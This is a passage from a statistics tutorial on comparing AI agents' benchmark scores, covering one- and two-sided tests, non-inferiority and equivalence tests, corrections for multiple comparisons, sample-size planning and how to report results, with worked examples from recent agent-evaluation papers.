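A permutation test on the mean is a good alternative for the first row when samples are small and the agents' score distributions probably have similar shapes. If the shapes differ, Welch's test is safer. The plan should also specify any log transform or other rescaling.

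If one agent may have rare failures, the number of runs matters more than the choice of test. A 95% chance of seeing at least one failure requires 59 runs if 5% of runs fail and 29 if 10% do. Ten runs without a failure are compatible with a true failure rate as high as 26%. When many more runs would be impractical, it is best to report the number of failures separately and limit the claim to the agent's usual performance.

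A quantile plot of the residuals or differences is still worth making after the experiment. A value like C's −30 may come from a crashed simulator or a weakness in the agent, and either should be investigated. If the plot casts doubt on the planned test, the researcher can add a second test and report both results, keeping the planned one as the main result.

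## One-sided and two-sided alternatives

A two-sided alternative is that two agents differ in either direction. A one-sided alternative is that one specific agent is better, for example that agent C scores higher than agent A. The null hypothesis is then that C is equal to or worse than A.

The choice of alternative determines which results count as at least as extreme as the observed one. If C comes out ahead, a two-sided p-value includes results that favour either agent at least as strongly, while a one-sided p-value includes only those that favour C. For a symmetric test, such as the paired t-test or the signed-rank test, the one-sided p-value is half the two-sided one when the result is in the predicted direction. When the result is in the opposite direction, the one-sided p-value is above 0.5 and approaches 1 as the evidence against the prediction strengthens.

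The three paired tests give the following p-values for C and A in the running example.

| Test | Alternative: C is better | Alternative: C is worse | Alternative: C differs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Signed-rank test | 0.042 | 0.968 | 0.084 |
| Paired t-test | 0.34 | 0.66 | 0.69 |
| Sign test | 0.011 | 0.999 | 0.021 |

Whether the signed-rank test gives a significant result at the 5% level depends on the choice of alternative. The choice makes no practical difference to the t-test. The signed-rank test's two one-sided p-values add up to slightly more than 1 because both include the probability of the observed result.

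### The case for naming a direction

Most claims about new agents are directional. A team that proposes agent C wants to know whether it beats agent A. Lakens (2016) argues that a one-sided test answers such a question more efficiently than a two-sided one, and gives the example of a lecturer who will introduce quizzes only if they raise exam grades.

In a large experiment where a two-sided test at the 5% level has 80% power, a one-sided test at the same level has about 88%. The researcher can instead use the one-sided test to keep 80% power with about 21% fewer runs. In very small experiments, the choice of alternative can determine whether a significant result is possible. If an agent wins in all five environments, a one-sided alternative lowers the exact signed-rank p-value from 0.0625 to 0.031.

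The false positive rate stays at 5% if the researcher chose the direction in advance. *One-tailed tests* (2024) defends one-sided tests only when they are clearly preregistered, meaning that the researcher recorded them publicly before collecting the data. It describes them as especially suitable for applied questions, replications, and situations where an effect in the unexpected direction would be meaningless.

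### Choosing the direction after seeing the scores

The main practical objection to one-sided tests is that readers often can't tell when the researcher chose the direction. Hurlbert and Lombardi (2009), in *Final collapse of the Neyman-Pearson decision theoretic framework*, describe the temptation to turn a two-sided p-value of 0.08 into 0.04 by inventing a prediction afterwards. The signed-rank result for C is almost exactly this case. East Carolina University's *One-Tailed NHST*, a guide for psychology students, also warns that readers will be most suspicious when only the one-sided p-value is below 0.05.

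A researcher who always picks the direction that the data favour, or who runs both one-sided tests, has a false positive rate of 10%, because 5% of results fall in each tail. The developers of AFNI, a brain-imaging program from the US National Institute of Mental Health, point out that researchers who run a pair of one-sided tests are asking the same question as they would with one two-sided test, and that they inflate the false positive rate unless they correct for running two.

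Preregistration answers this objection completely. A statement in the finished paper that the team expected C to win is only weak evidence that the team planned a one-sided test, because almost every team expects its own agent to win.

### Results in the unexpected direction

The other objection applies even to preregistered tests. Suppose a team predicts that B will beat A, but B loses by 5.3 points with the same variability as in the running example. The one-sided p-value is 0.9996. Under the plan, the team can report only that it found no evidence of an improvement, as it would if B had led by a negligible amount.

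In *When should we use one-tailed hypothesis testing?*, Ruxton and Neuhäuser (2010) ask researchers who use a one-tailed test to explain in their papers why they are more interested in one direction than the other, and why they would treat a large difference in the unexpected direction the same as a non-significant difference in the expected one.

Lakens replies that a surprising result can be interesting without being a test of the original hypothesis. The researcher can describe it and then test it on new data. A team using simulations can often do this within days by rerunning both agents with new seeds or in new environments, so the reply is stronger here than for most research. If each run is expensive, though, the follow-up may never happen, which weakens the reply.

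The purpose of a comparison of agents determines whether it can meet the requirement. A company that already uses A may plan to switch to C only if C is better. It will keep A whether C is equal or worse, so the two results lead to the same action. A published comparison seldom meets the requirement, because some readers may already use C and would want to know if it is worse.

Hurlbert and Lombardi are much more critical of one-sided tests. They surveyed the 1989 and 2005 volumes of two biology journals and found one-sided tests in more than 24% of articles in *Animal Behaviour* and more than 13% in *Oecologia*. They concluded that none of these hundreds of tests was logically justified, and that such tests are rarely appropriate in any field.

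That verdict follows partly from their rejection of fixed significance levels. If 0.049 and 0.051 mean practically the same thing, there is little reason to halve a p-value to get it below a threshold. They prefer three possible conclusions: the difference is positive, it is negative, or the researcher suspends judgement. However, they accept fixed levels for uses like industrial quality control, where a test result determines an action. The company's decision about C is of this kind, so their argument is much stronger against one-sided tests in research papers than against the company's test.

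Rice and Gaines (1994), in *Heads I Win, Tails You Lose*, acknowledge that large changes in the unexpected direction pose a dilemma for one-sided tests, but they also stress how much power these tests add. As a compromise, they propose dividing the 5% unequally, for instance with 4% for the predicted direction and 1% for the other. Lakens recommends the same approach in a second blog post. An experiment with 80% power under an even split would have about 85% under this one, which is most of the gain from a fully one-sided test, and a harmful difference could still be significant. C would narrowly miss significance under this rule, because 0.042 is above 0.04.

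### The 0.025 convention in clinical trials

ICH E9, an international regulatory guideline for clinical trials that the US FDA published in 1998, asks researchers to justify one-sided tests in advance. It acknowledges that statisticians disagree about these tests, but calls it preferable to halve the usual two-sided significance level for them, from 0.05 to 0.025.

This convention removes the incentive to choose a one-sided test for its smaller p-value. C's one-sided p-value of 0.042 is not significant at 0.025, just as its two-sided p-value of 0.084 is not significant at 0.05. The convention also keeps the test consistent with the usual 95% confidence interval. A one-sided test at 0.05 can be significant even when the 95% interval includes zero, as with C, whose rank-based interval runs from −11 to 7.

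This gives up the extra power that was the main reason for a one-sided test. The loss is acceptable in published comparisons of agents, where preregistration is hard to enforce and a decline in performance matters to readers. A one-sided level of 0.05 is defensible when a recorded plan ties the result to a decision and the team would act the same way whether the new agent was equally good or worse.

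### Omnibus tests and predicted orders

ANOVA and the Kruskal-Wallis test are non-directional, although their p-values come from only one tail of a distribution. The F and H statistics depend on squared differences, so they increase when any agent's scores move away from the others' in either direction. With two agents, F = *t*², so the upper tail of F contains both tails of *t* and the p-value is already two-sided. With three or more agents, halving the p-value is unjustified because the alternative hypothesis, that the agents differ, has no opposite direction. The same applies to the Friedman test.

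Researchers sometimes predict a complete order of the agents, for example that scores will rise with the amount of training or the size of an agent's memory. The Jonckheere-Terpstra test checks such a prediction for independent runs. It counts how many pairs of runs from different agents have the higher score in the run of the agent predicted to score higher.

Suppose a researcher had predicted that the three agents in the ANOVA example would rank J, K, L from lowest to highest. Each pair of agents provides 5 × 5 = 25 comparisons. K beats J in 20, L beats J in all 25, and L beats K in 23. The predicted order therefore holds in 68 of the 75 comparisons, compared with an expected 37.5 if the agents were equally good. Only 237 of the 756,756 possible divisions of the ranks among the agents give a total of 68 or more, so p is about 0.0003. The exact Kruskal-Wallis p-value for the same data is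 0.003, about nine times as large.

The gain depends on predicting the order correctly. If the researcher had predicted K, J, L, the total would have been 53 and p would have been about 0.06. A significant result also doesn't show that every step is an improvement. Here L is so far ahead that the result would support the predicted order even if J and K were equally good. Page's test is the equivalent for matched scores, and it ranks the agents within each environment as the Friedman test does.

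### A large one-sided p-value is not evidence of the opposite

The null hypothesis of a one-sided test, "the new method is no better", sounds like a finding, so a non-significant result is easy to misread. Almuzairee, Hansen and Christensen (2024) misread one in *A Recipe for Unbounded Data Augmentation in Visual Reinforcement Learning*, in an otherwise careful description of their tests. They developed SADA, a method that trains agents to cope with rotated, shifted or recoloured camera images. They trained agents with SADA and three existing methods, using five seeds for each, and compared SADA with each of the others using one-sided Welch's t-tests with Holm's correction for the three comparisons.

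For two methods 𝒜 and ℬ, the hypotheses were

H₀: 𝒜 ≤ ℬ

H₁: 𝒜 > ℬ

Almuzairee and colleagues correctly write that a p-value above 0.05 means they cannot reject H₀. They add that the mean of 𝒜 is then "statistically significantly less" than or equal to the mean of ℬ, which does not follow. A large p-value shows that the data are compatible with H₀, but the data may be just as compatible with a real advantage for 𝒜.

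One of the paper's own results shows how misleading this reading can be. In a task where a simulated figure learns to walk and then sees slightly rotated images, SADA averaged 728 when trained on geometric changes to the images, and the next best method averaged 431. SADA's standard deviation was 369, which suggests that at least one of its five runs failed almost completely. The lead of nearly 300 points was not significant. The one-sided p-value works out at roughly 0.07 to 0.09, depending on how the standard deviations were calculated, so the paper's rule would class SADA as significantly no better than the next best method.

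Showing that SADA was worse would require the opposite test, with H₁: 𝒜 < ℬ. Its p-value here would be above 0.9. The mistaken rule also makes false conclusions more likely in small experiments. If a new method is better but an experiment has only 30% power to detect the improvement, researchers using the rule will conclude that the method is significantly no better 70% of the time.

In the paper's tables, an asterisk marks a method that was significantly better than all the others. On a running task with recoloured images, the asterisk went to an existing method, DrQ, which scored 341 against SADA's 252. One-sided tests of whether SADA was better could not have produced that asterisk. The team must have run one-sided tests in both directions or in whichever direction the scores pointed, which allows a false positive rate of up to 10% for each pair before Holm's correction. The team deserves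 credit for marking a result against its own method, but it should have used two-sided tests.

Neither problem changes the main conclusion. In the tests on averages across all tasks in DMC-GB2, the paper's main benchmark, the largest one-sided p-value was 0.016, so all of these results would remain significant if the p-values were doubled.

### Showing that a new agent is no worse

Sometimes the claim is that a cheaper or faster agent is no less safe than the current one. A non-inferiority test can support this claim because its null hypothesis is that safety declines by a meaningful amount. A non-significant difference doesn't support it, and the FDA guideline describes inferring non-inferiority from such a result as inappropriate.

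The researcher first sets a margin, which the guideline defines as the largest difference that would be acceptable in practice. *Humans vs. Machines* (2026), a comparison of AI agents and people at working out how unfamiliar software functions, used a margin of one point on its scale of understanding. With *D* for the agent's mean score minus the mean of the best human group, the hypotheses were

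H₀: *D* ≤ −1

H₁: *D* > −1

A small p-value is then evidence that the agent is less than one point worse. The test is one-sided, but the usual objections hardly apply, because the claim fixes the direction and an agent that turns out to be much worse fails the test.

Suppose that the scores measure safety and that a loss of up to 3 points relative to A is acceptable. For C, the test adds this margin to its average lead of 1.5 points over A and divides by the standard error, so *t* = (1.5 + 3)/3.59 = 1.25 and the one-sided p-value is about 0.12. The test does not show that C is non-inferior, even though C is ahead on average, because its true average could plausibly be more than 3 points below A's. B passes easily, with *t* = 7.7.

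*Certifying Model Upgrades with Slice-Wise Non-Regression and Incumbent Fallback* (2026) shows how much the choice of rule can matter. In its example, a new model is truly worse by 0.20, the largest acceptable loss is 0.05, and the standard error is 0.10. The table gives the probability of releasing this model, both in that case and in an experiment a quarter of the size, which doubles the standard error.

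| Release rule | Standard error 0.10 | Standard error 0.20 |
|---|---|---|
| The estimated loss is within the margin | 6.7% | 23% |
| No significant evidence of an excessive loss | 56% | 81% |
| Non-inferiority shown at the 5% level | 0.08% | 0.8% |

Under the middle rule, a developer can make release more likely by testing less. Correcting for multiple comparisons makes release even more likely, because blocking it then requires stronger evidence of harm.

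Non-inferiority tests often need large experiments. *Stateful CARS* (2026) used 15 tasks from τ-bench, a benchmark of simulated customer service, to test a method for agents that must follow set policies. The average difference in reward was zero to three decimal places, and the 95% interval across six experimental variants ran from −0.089 to 0.100. The lower end is just inside the margin of 0.10, but four of the six variants failed the test individually because their intervals were too wide. The paper reasonably leaves non-inferiority unresolved and estimates that an answer would take 10 to 100 times as many tasks.

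*CoVeR* (2026), on agents that search for documents to answer questions, could not show non-inferiority within a margin of one percentage point on one data set because the experiment was too small to detect such a difference. It used the 0.025 significance level common in clinical trials and specified the test before the full experiment. In *REFLEX with Jev for Efficient Selective Control in LLM Agents* (2026), the Kimi-based agent showed no significant decline, but the lower end of its interval was −0.050, which exceeded the allowed decline of 0.02, so the paper does not claim non-inferiority.

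The margin is the easiest part of the test to abuse, since any agent is non-inferior if the margin is wide enough. *ETA* (2026), on agents that call software tools, set its margin before examining the effect of its method, using the largest difference between runs that should have made the same decisions. Setting the margin first prevents the researcher from fitting it to the result, but this margin reflects noise rather than acceptable harm. A noisier experiment would get a wider margin, so a margin based on practical consequences is better for a claim about safety.

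The FDA guideline adds that flaws in an experiment tend to favour a finding of no difference. For example, if a grader misses most unsafe actions, a dangerous agent and a safe one will get similar scores. *ETA* avoided a related problem by comparing individual actions rather than completed tasks. Its agents completed only 26 to 30 of 155 tasks, and an agent that got nine of ten actions right could receive the same task score as one that got none right.

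To claim that two agents are equivalent, the researcher needs a margin on both sides. *Humans vs. Machines* used two one-sided tests, one to rule out a decline of a point or more and the other to rule out an improvement of that size.

### What to report

*One- versus two-tailed hypothesis tests in contemporary educational research* found that researchers in education and psychology rarely stated in their articles whether their tests were one- or two-tailed. In work on agents, Panahi and colleagues likewise report significant sign tests without specifying the alternative, although their results are significant either way.

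A report of a one-sided test should state both hypotheses, the direction, when the researcher fixed it and where the plan is on record. It should also name the software option and give the two-sided p-value beside the one-sided one, so that readers can apply their own standard. For a non-inferiority test, the margin and the reason for it are essential too. A report on C might read:

> Before running the agents, we planned to test the null hypothesis that C does not tend to score higher than A (H₀) against the alternative that it does (H₁), at a one-sided level of 0.025. An exact Wilcoxon signed-rank test on ten environments (SciPy, `alternative="greater"`, differences C − A) gave W+ = 45, with a one-sided p-value of 0.042 and a two-sided p-value of 0.084.

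The report should state the order of subtraction because the software applies the one-sided alternative to the first set of scores minus the second. Entering A before C with the same option would give p = 0.968.

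## Many comparisons and small samples: controlling false positives and false negatives

With *m* independent tests of equally good agents at the 0.05 level, the chance of at least one false positive is 1 − 0.95^*m*, which is 23% for five tests and 64% for 20. This chance rises roughly linearly over the first few tests and then more slowly. Colas and colleagues write that it rises linearly with the number of tests, which would put it at 100% for 20 tests.

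Tests that share an agent are correlated, which usually lowers the chance of at least one false positive slightly. For the three pairwise tests among three equally good agents, each at the 0.05 level, the chance is 12% rather than the 14% for independent tests. Correlation doesn't change the average number of false positives, so 20 tests of equally good agents at that level still produce one on average.

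Corrections for multiple tests reduce false positives by requiring stronger evidence, so they also increase false negatives. Small experiments already miss many real differences, which makes it important to limit the number of comparisons.

### The family of comparisons

A family of comparisons is the set of tests over which the researcher wants to limit the chance of any false positive. It may cover pairs of agents, metrics, environments or all three. Comparing every pair among ten agents on four metrics takes 180 tests, while comparing nine new agents with one baseline on a single main metric takes nine.

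The researcher should define the family of tests before seeing any p-values. *Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace* (2026) proposes that tests belong to the same family if the researcher was free to pick the most favourable result from them. If a team would announce success when any one of six metrics improved, the six tests form a family. If the team named one metric as decisive in advance, that test needs no correction. A claim that B beats A on all six metrics also needs no correction, because every test must be significant, so each extra test makes the claim harder to support.

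Papers differ in how many comparisons they include in a family. *Decoupling Perception from Description* (2026) designated the ten comparisons between its own model and ten others as its primary family and treated the remaining results as secondary. *Resolution Diagnostics for Paired LLM Evaluation* (Kotawala, 2026) considers both the nine pairs of adjacent models and all 45 pairs in a leaderboard of ten. In the running example, the p-value of 0.004 for B against A would remain significant after a Bonferroni correction for nine tests but not for 45.

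*How to Do Statistical Evaluations in ECE/CS Papers* (2026) points out that choosing a metric, a cut-off or a subset of results after looking at the data makes the effective number of tests much larger than the reported number. No formula can correct for these uncounted tests. The paper recommends fixing these choices in advance and reporting every configuration, including the unfavourable ones.

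### Bonferroni and Holm

The Bonferroni correction divides the significance level by the number of tests, *m*, or equivalently multiplies each p-value by *m*. It works because the probability of at least one false positive is never more than the sum of the tests' individual false positive probabilities, which is at most 0.05 when each test uses a level of 0.05/*m*. The tests don't need to be independent, contrary to a criticism that Demšar repeats from an earlier paper, but the correction is stricter than necessary when they are strongly correlated.

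Holm's method is less strict and gives the same protection.

1. Sort the p-values from smallest to largest.
2. Compare the smallest with 0.05/*m*. If it is larger than that, stop, because no difference is significant.
3. Otherwise, count that difference as significant and compare the next p-value with 0.05/(*m* − 1), the one after that with 0.05/(*m* − 2), and so on.
4. Stop at the first p-value that exceeds its cut-off. That difference and all the remaining ones are not significant.

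To correct the p-values, the researcher multiplies the smallest by *m*, the next smallest by *m* − 1, and so on. If a corrected value is lower than the one before it, the researcher raises it to match. The following results come from Demšar's comparison of three tuned versions of a decision-tree program with the untuned original.

| Tuned version | p | Holm's cut-off | Corrected p |
|---|---|---|---|
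| Both settings | 0.016 | 0.05/3 = 0.017 | 0.048 |
| First setting only | 0.019 | 0.05/2 = 0.025 | 0.048 |
| Second setting only | 0.607 | 0.05 | 0.607 |

Holm's method finds two significant improvements. Bonferroni finds only one, because it compares all three p-values with 0.017.

Holm's method limits false positives even though its cut-off gets easier to pass after each significant result. Suppose that three out of ten tests compare equally good agents. Before the first false positive, the method can have counted at most seven differences as significant, so it is still dividing 0.05 by at least three. A false positive therefore requires at least one of the three tests of equally good agents to have a p-value of 0.05/3 or less, and the probability of that is at most 0.05.

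This reasoning also holds for correlated tests. *The Trace Is the State* (2026) relies on it for a family of four benchmarks, because the same trained models produced the scores on all four. Holm's method never finds fewer differences than Bonferroni, so Bonferroni's main advantage is simplicity in planning and in computing confidence intervals.

In the running example, suppose the researcher planned two comparisons, B with A and C with A, using the signed-rank test. Holm's method doubles the smaller p-value from 0.004 to 0.008 and leaves the larger one at 0.084, so only B is significantly better than A. Adding a third comparison, B with C, would raise the adjusted p-values to 0.012 and 0.17.

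A large family of tests can make it impossible for rank-based tests to reach significance. With ten environments, the exact two-sided signed-rank p-value cannot be lower than 2/1,024, or about 0.002. In a family of more than 25 tests, that minimum is too high to pass the first step of Holm's method, even if one agent wins in every environment. Comparing all pairs of eight agents takes 28 tests, so it requires at least 11 environments.

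Other methods gain power by using the relationships between tests. *How to Run Statistics over LLM Judges and Trust the Results* (Arawjo, 2026) simulates several corrections on small evaluations and recommends two.

- Shaffer's method uses logic. If B differs from A, C cannot be equal to both, so at most one of the two remaining null hypotheses can be true. In the family of three, the p-value for C against A would therefore stay at 0.084 instead of doubling.
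- The Romano-Wolf method resamples the scores to estimate how strongly the tests are correlated. Arawjo recommends it only with 30 or more items, because it is unstable in smaller samples.

### When to run an omnibus test first

An omnibus test should come first if the question is whether any agents differ, or if the follow-up test is meant to be run after one, as Nemenyi's usually is. An omnibus test is unnecessary for a short list of planned comparisons, because Holm's method controls false positives without it.

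Requiring a significant omnibus test anyway can hide real differences. In the running example, the repeated-measures ANOVA was not significant, so this requirement would have ended the analysis before anyone compared B with A.

A significant omnibus test also doesn't remove the need for a correction. If one of four agents is far worse than three equally good ones, the omnibus test will almost always be significant. Uncorrected pairwise tests among the three good agents then have about a 12% chance of at least one false positive.

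Planned comparisons with a baseline also need a smaller correction than tests of all pairs, because *k* agents give only *k* − 1 comparisons instead of *k*(*k* − 1)/2. Demšar therefore advises against testing all pairs when the question is only whether a new method beats the existing ones.

### Controlling the false-discovery rate

With hundreds of tests, avoiding even one false positive may reduce power too much. The false-discovery rate is the expected share of false positives among the significant results, as *Why Prompt Optimization Works, and Why It Sometimes Doesn't* (2026) explains. At a rate of 5%, a list of 40 significant differences would contain about two false ones on average.

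The Benjamini-Hochberg procedure is the usual way to control the false discovery rate, which is the expected share of false positives among the significant results. It sorts the p-values from *m* tests, finds the largest *i* for which the *i*th smallest is at most 0.05 × *i*/*m*, and counts that result and all those with smaller p-values as significant. This is guaranteed to keep the rate at or below 5% when the tests are independent or have some forms of positive correlation.

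This approach suits a search through many environments for ones worth studying further. It is less suitable for claiming that one particular agent is better, because any single significant result may be a false positive. Demšar considers it less suitable for comparing algorithms because the researcher has to decide what false-discovery rate is acceptable, but this objection is weak, since choosing a significance level always requires a similar decision.

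### Eleven coding agents in a game engine

*GameEngineBench* (La, Jo and colleagues, 2026) tested agents on 110 programming tasks from video games built with Unreal Engine 5. Agents had to write missing C++ code, and hidden tests checked whether the game behaved correctly, often with several players connected over a network. A task counted as solved only if every test passed. Eleven configurations attempted every task once, and each solved between 8 and 51 tasks. A configuration combined a language model, a reasoning-effort setting and the program around the model.

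Eleven configurations make 55 pairs. The team compared each pair with an exact McNemar test and applied Holm's method to all 55 p-values. After this correction, 27 pairs differed significantly, and the paper labels the other 28 "ties".

One of the ties is between Claude Fable 5, which solved 51 tasks, and Claude Opus 4.8 at maximum effort, which solved 35. Fable 5 solved 21 tasks that Opus 4.8 did not, and Opus 4.8 solved five that Fable 5 did not. The p-value is 0.0025, which the paper rounds to 0.003. Since 27 pairs had smaller p-values, Holm's method multiplied this one by 28, giving 0.070.

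A different family of comparisons would have changed the result. If the team had planned to compare only Fable 5 with the other ten configurations, Holm's method would have multiplied the same p-value by three, giving about 0.007, and all ten of Fable 5's leads would have been significant. Choosing that family now would not be legitimate, because the team would be singling out Fable 5 after seeing its scores. With all 55 pairs, the Benjamini-Hochberg procedure would have found significant differences in 37 pairs instead of 27.

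A "tie" here means that the data were insufficient to determine which agent was better, not that the two are equally good. The 95% confidence interval for Fable 5's lead over Opus 4.8 runs from about 6 to 23 percentage points, and a Bonferroni correction for 55 comparisons widens it to about −0.1 to 29. Both intervals are compatible with a very large advantage for Fable 5.

Treating ties as equality also leads to a contradiction. Fable 5 ties with Opus 4.8, and Opus 4.8 ties with GPT-5.5 at medium effort, so all three would have to be equal. But Fable 5 and GPT-5.5 at medium effort differ significantly (23 tasks against 1, corrected p < 0.001).

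Some of the ties are probably real differences that the experiment was too small to confirm. Eleven of the 28 ties had p-values below 0.05 before correction, whereas 28 pairs of equally good agents would produce only one or two such p-values on average. "Not separated" would be a better label than "tie". La and colleagues write in their main text that the tests "do not separate" the top four configurations.

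### How many runs or environments are enough

Colas and colleagues estimated how many runs per agent give 80% power for differences of half, one and two standard deviations.

| Relative effect size | Runs per agent for 80% power | Simulated power of Welch's test |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | about 100 | 69% with 50 runs, 94% with 100 |
| 1 | about 20 | 55% with 10 runs, 86% with 20 |
| 2 | 5 to 10 | 77% with 5 runs, 99% with 10 |

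The figure of 100 is higher than necessary because they tested no sample sizes between 50 and 100. The standard formula gives 64.

These figures apply to independent runs, where the noise in both agents' scores adds to the uncertainty. In a matched design, what matters is the standard deviation of the paired differences, *s*. To detect an average difference *d* with 80% power in a two-sided test at the 0.05 level, Kotawala's formula for the number of pairs is

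*n* = (1.96 + 0.84)² × *s*²/*d*² ≈ 7.85 × *s*²/*d*²

The 1.96 comes from the significance level and the 0.84 from the desired power. A paired t-test needs about two more pairs because it also estimates *s*. To detect a difference of half a standard deviation, the test needs 34 pairs if the agents' scores correlate at 0.5 and nine if they correlate at 0.9.

The number of environments needed depends heavily on occasional failures. B's differences from A have a standard deviation of 3.4, so detecting a 5-point lead takes about six environments. C's differences from A have a standard deviation of 11.4 because of its collapse in environment 8, so detecting the same lead takes about 43.

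A pilot experiment can supply *s*. Taking *d* from the pilot is risky, because a small pilot can exaggerate the difference and leave the main experiment with too few pairs. A safer value for *d* is the smallest difference that would matter in practice. If *d* is 0.1 and the paired differences in the pilot have a standard deviation of 0.3, the formula gives about 71 pairs.

Pass-or-fail scores usually require many more tasks. *Consistency Is Not Correction* (2026) compared language-model agents on 60 matched tasks. Even if a new version solves every task the old one solved, it must solve six more (10% of the tasks) for an exact test to find a significant difference. The power to detect a true improvement of 5 percentage points is only 7.9%, and reaching 80% would take 157 tasks. Most changes to an agent also cause some new failures. If the same 5-point gain came from solving 10% of tasks that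 the old version failed and failing 5% that it solved, the formula above gives about 460 tasks.

Low power also exaggerates the differences that do reach significance. In the 60-task experiment, a true 5-point improvement can be significant only if the measured improvement is at least 10 points.

Correcting for multiple comparisons increases the required sample size. Kotawala calculates that a Bonferroni correction for 40 tests multiplies it by 2.11. In *Plausible but Not Valid* (2026), which compares language models as survey respondents, 100 pairs were enough to detect a difference of 0.28 standard deviations in a single test. After correction for all 666 pairwise comparisons among 37 models, the smallest detectable difference was 0.48, and detecting a difference of 0.28 would take almost three times as many pairs.

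Researchers sometimes calculate power after the experiment, using the observed difference. This gives no information beyond the p-value, since a result with p = 0.05 always has an "observed power" of about 50%. A confidence interval is more informative at that stage.

### Non-significant differences in the hidden-rule study

*Toward a Metrology for Artificial Intelligence* describes repeated runs on the same hidden rule as "statistically indistinguishable" on any measure where a Kruskal-Wallis test was not significant. That was the case for 40 of 60 tests with five runs per set and 50 of 60 with 15 runs, an increase the paper takes as a sign of greater stability.

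In simulations by Colas and colleagues, a rank test comparing two sets of five runs had only about a 20% chance of detecting a difference of one standard deviation, so a non-significant result is likely even when the difference is that large.

The significant results are more informative. If repeated runs came from the same distribution, about three of the 60 tests would be significant by chance, whatever the number of runs. The study found 20 significant results with five runs and 10 with 15 runs. The three measures are correlated, so the count could vary considerably, but 20 is too many to attribute to chance. Either the sets of runs differed in some way or the runs within a set were not independent.

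The study also measured how different two rules were by comparing them with the Mann-Whitney test and treating 1 − p as the distance between them. But when two distributions are identical, every p-value between 0 and 1 is about equally likely, so two equally difficult rules would be about 0.5 apart on average. The distance between rules that differ would grow with the number of runs, even if their difficulty stayed the same. The difference between the rules' median learning times, with a confidence interval, would be a better measure.

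*Memory Canonicalization* (2026) interprets a similar result more carefully. It compared two ways of preparing memories for language models on 172 matched items and found a difference of 0.009 (p = 0.46 with the paired t-test and 0.73 with the signed-rank test). The smallest difference it could detect with 80% power was about 0.033, so it concludes that it cannot distinguish a small effect from no effect.

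### Confidence intervals and equivalence tests

A confidence interval shows which differences remain plausible. The 95% interval for C's average lead over A runs from −6.6 to 9.6 points, which includes zero but also large differences in either direction.

To claim that two agents are practically equal, the researcher needs an equivalence test, which extends the non-inferiority test by setting a margin, Δ, in both directions. With *D* for the true average difference, the test has two null hypotheses:

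*D* ≤ −Δ

*D* ≥ Δ

The researcher tests each null hypothesis at the 5% level and claims equivalence only after rejecting both. For t-tests, this gives the same answer as checking whether the 90% confidence interval for the difference lies entirely between −Δ and Δ. The interval is 90% rather than 95% because each test leaves out 5% at one end.

Suppose a difference of up to 3 points would not matter in the running example. The 90% interval for C against A runs from −5.1 to 8.1, so the data show neither a difference nor equivalence. If C and A had the same true mean and their differences varied this much, showing equivalence with 80% power would take about 125 environments.

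An experiment can also show both a difference and equivalence within a chosen margin. *Direct Preference Density Alignment for Conversational Audio Equalization* (2026) compared a small language model with GPT-4o mini on a five-point rating scale, using a margin of 0.25 points. The 90% interval for the difference ran from 0.002 to 0.229, which is entirely above zero but within the margin. A margin of 0.2 would not have shown equivalence.

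*The Organization of Inference* (2026) tested equivalence on 40 matched tasks with a margin of 10 percentage points. One method's success rate was about 10 points below another's, right at the margin, so the test gave p = 0.50. The paper acknowledges that its records contain no practical reason for choosing that margin.

Some researchers start from their data and report the narrowest equivalence margin the data would satisfy. *LLM-as-a-Judge Version Shift* (2026) does this but calls the results "exclusion bounds" rather than evidence of equivalence. One of its replications could exclude only differences larger than 0.427 standard deviations, and the paper treats that result as inconclusive.

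Equivalence tests on many pairs may also need a correction for multiple comparisons, depending on the claim. *Response drift across frontier large language models* (2026) tested all 28 pairs of eight models with a margin of 5 percentage points, and repeated the tests with margins of 3 and 7. The claim that all eight models are equivalent needs no correction, because all 28 tests must succeed, but a claim about only the pairs that passed would need one.

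Equivalence is hard to show even for the closest results in *GameEngineBench*. GPT-5.5 solved 38 tasks at high effort and 37 at extra-high effort. The 90% interval for the difference runs from about −5 to 7 percentage points, so these results would fail an equivalence test with a margin of 5 points.

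## Reporting the result: text, tables and bold type

A p-value of 0.004 could come from ten environments or from 200 runs that the researcher wrongly treated as independent. Readers can tell which only if the report describes the analysis in enough detail for someone else to repeat it. Many reports lack that detail. *Report from Dagstuhl Seminar 23031* (2023), on experiments in information retrieval, lists tests with unstated hypotheses among the faults of published papers.

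### What a reader needs

The table shows the necessary items for one comparison.

| Item | B against A in the running example |
|---|---|
| Unit and number of observations | Ten environments; each score is the mean of 20 runs |
| Design | Matched by environment |
| Test and variant | Wilcoxon signed-rank test, exact; no zeros or ties |
| Alternative | Two-sided |
| Statistic | W+ = 54, W− = 1 |
| P-value | 0.004 |
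| Correction | Holm's method for two planned comparisons; p = 0.008 |
| Effect size with 95% interval | 5.5 points (3 to 8) |
| Exclusions | None |
| Software | SciPy, with its version number and any options |

A *t*, F or H statistic also needs its degrees of freedom, which for *t* and F show what the researcher counted as an observation. A result of *t*(9) comes from ten pairs, whereas *t*(199) would mean that the researcher had paired the 200 individual runs. With three agents in ten environments, F(2,18) comes from a repeated-measures ANOVA and F(2,27) from a one-way ANOVA that ignored the matching.

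Exclusions can matter more than any other item. If a team dropped environment 8 as a suspected crash, the paired t-test for C against A would give p ≈ 0.0006 instead of 0.69. A report should therefore list every run or environment the team removed or repeated, and why.

An effect size should be reported with its definition, including which standard deviation it uses. B's lead of 5.3 points is 0.2 standard deviations of the scores but 1.56 standard deviations of the paired differences. By a common convention, 0.2 is small and 0.8 is large, so the same lead could count as small or very large. Giving the lead in points avoids this problem when readers understand the scale.

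In a matched design, the confidence interval should be for the difference between the agents. The 95% interval for A's average is 35 to 71, and B's is 39 to 78. These overlap almost completely, but the interval for B's lead, 2.9 to 7.7, excludes zero.

*How to Do Statistical Evaluations in ECE/CS Papers* also recommends reporting the seeds, the hardware and the parameter-tuning procedure, which should be the same for the baseline and the new agent. If a team tunes only its own agent, a small p-value may reflect the tuning.

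### A model sentence for each test

These examples use results from the earlier calculations. The first two concern agents J, K and L.

> We trained each of three agents five times in one environment, with a different seed for each of the 15 runs. A one-way ANOVA on the final scores gave F(2,12) = 11.77, p = 0.0015, ω² = 0.59. In Tukey's test, L scored 11 points higher than J (95% simultaneous interval 4.9 to 17.1) and 7 points higher than K (0.9 to 13.1). The 4-point difference between K and J was not significant (−2.1 to 10.1).

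> On the same 15 runs, an exact Kruskal-Wallis test gave H(2) = 9.38, p = 0.003, with mean ranks of 4.0 for J, 7.4 for K and 12.6 for L. In Dunn's test with Holm's correction for three pairs, only L and J differed significantly (p = 0.007). The median of the 25 differences between an L run and a J run was 11 points (uncorrected 95% interval 5 to 17).

The other two concern agents A and B.

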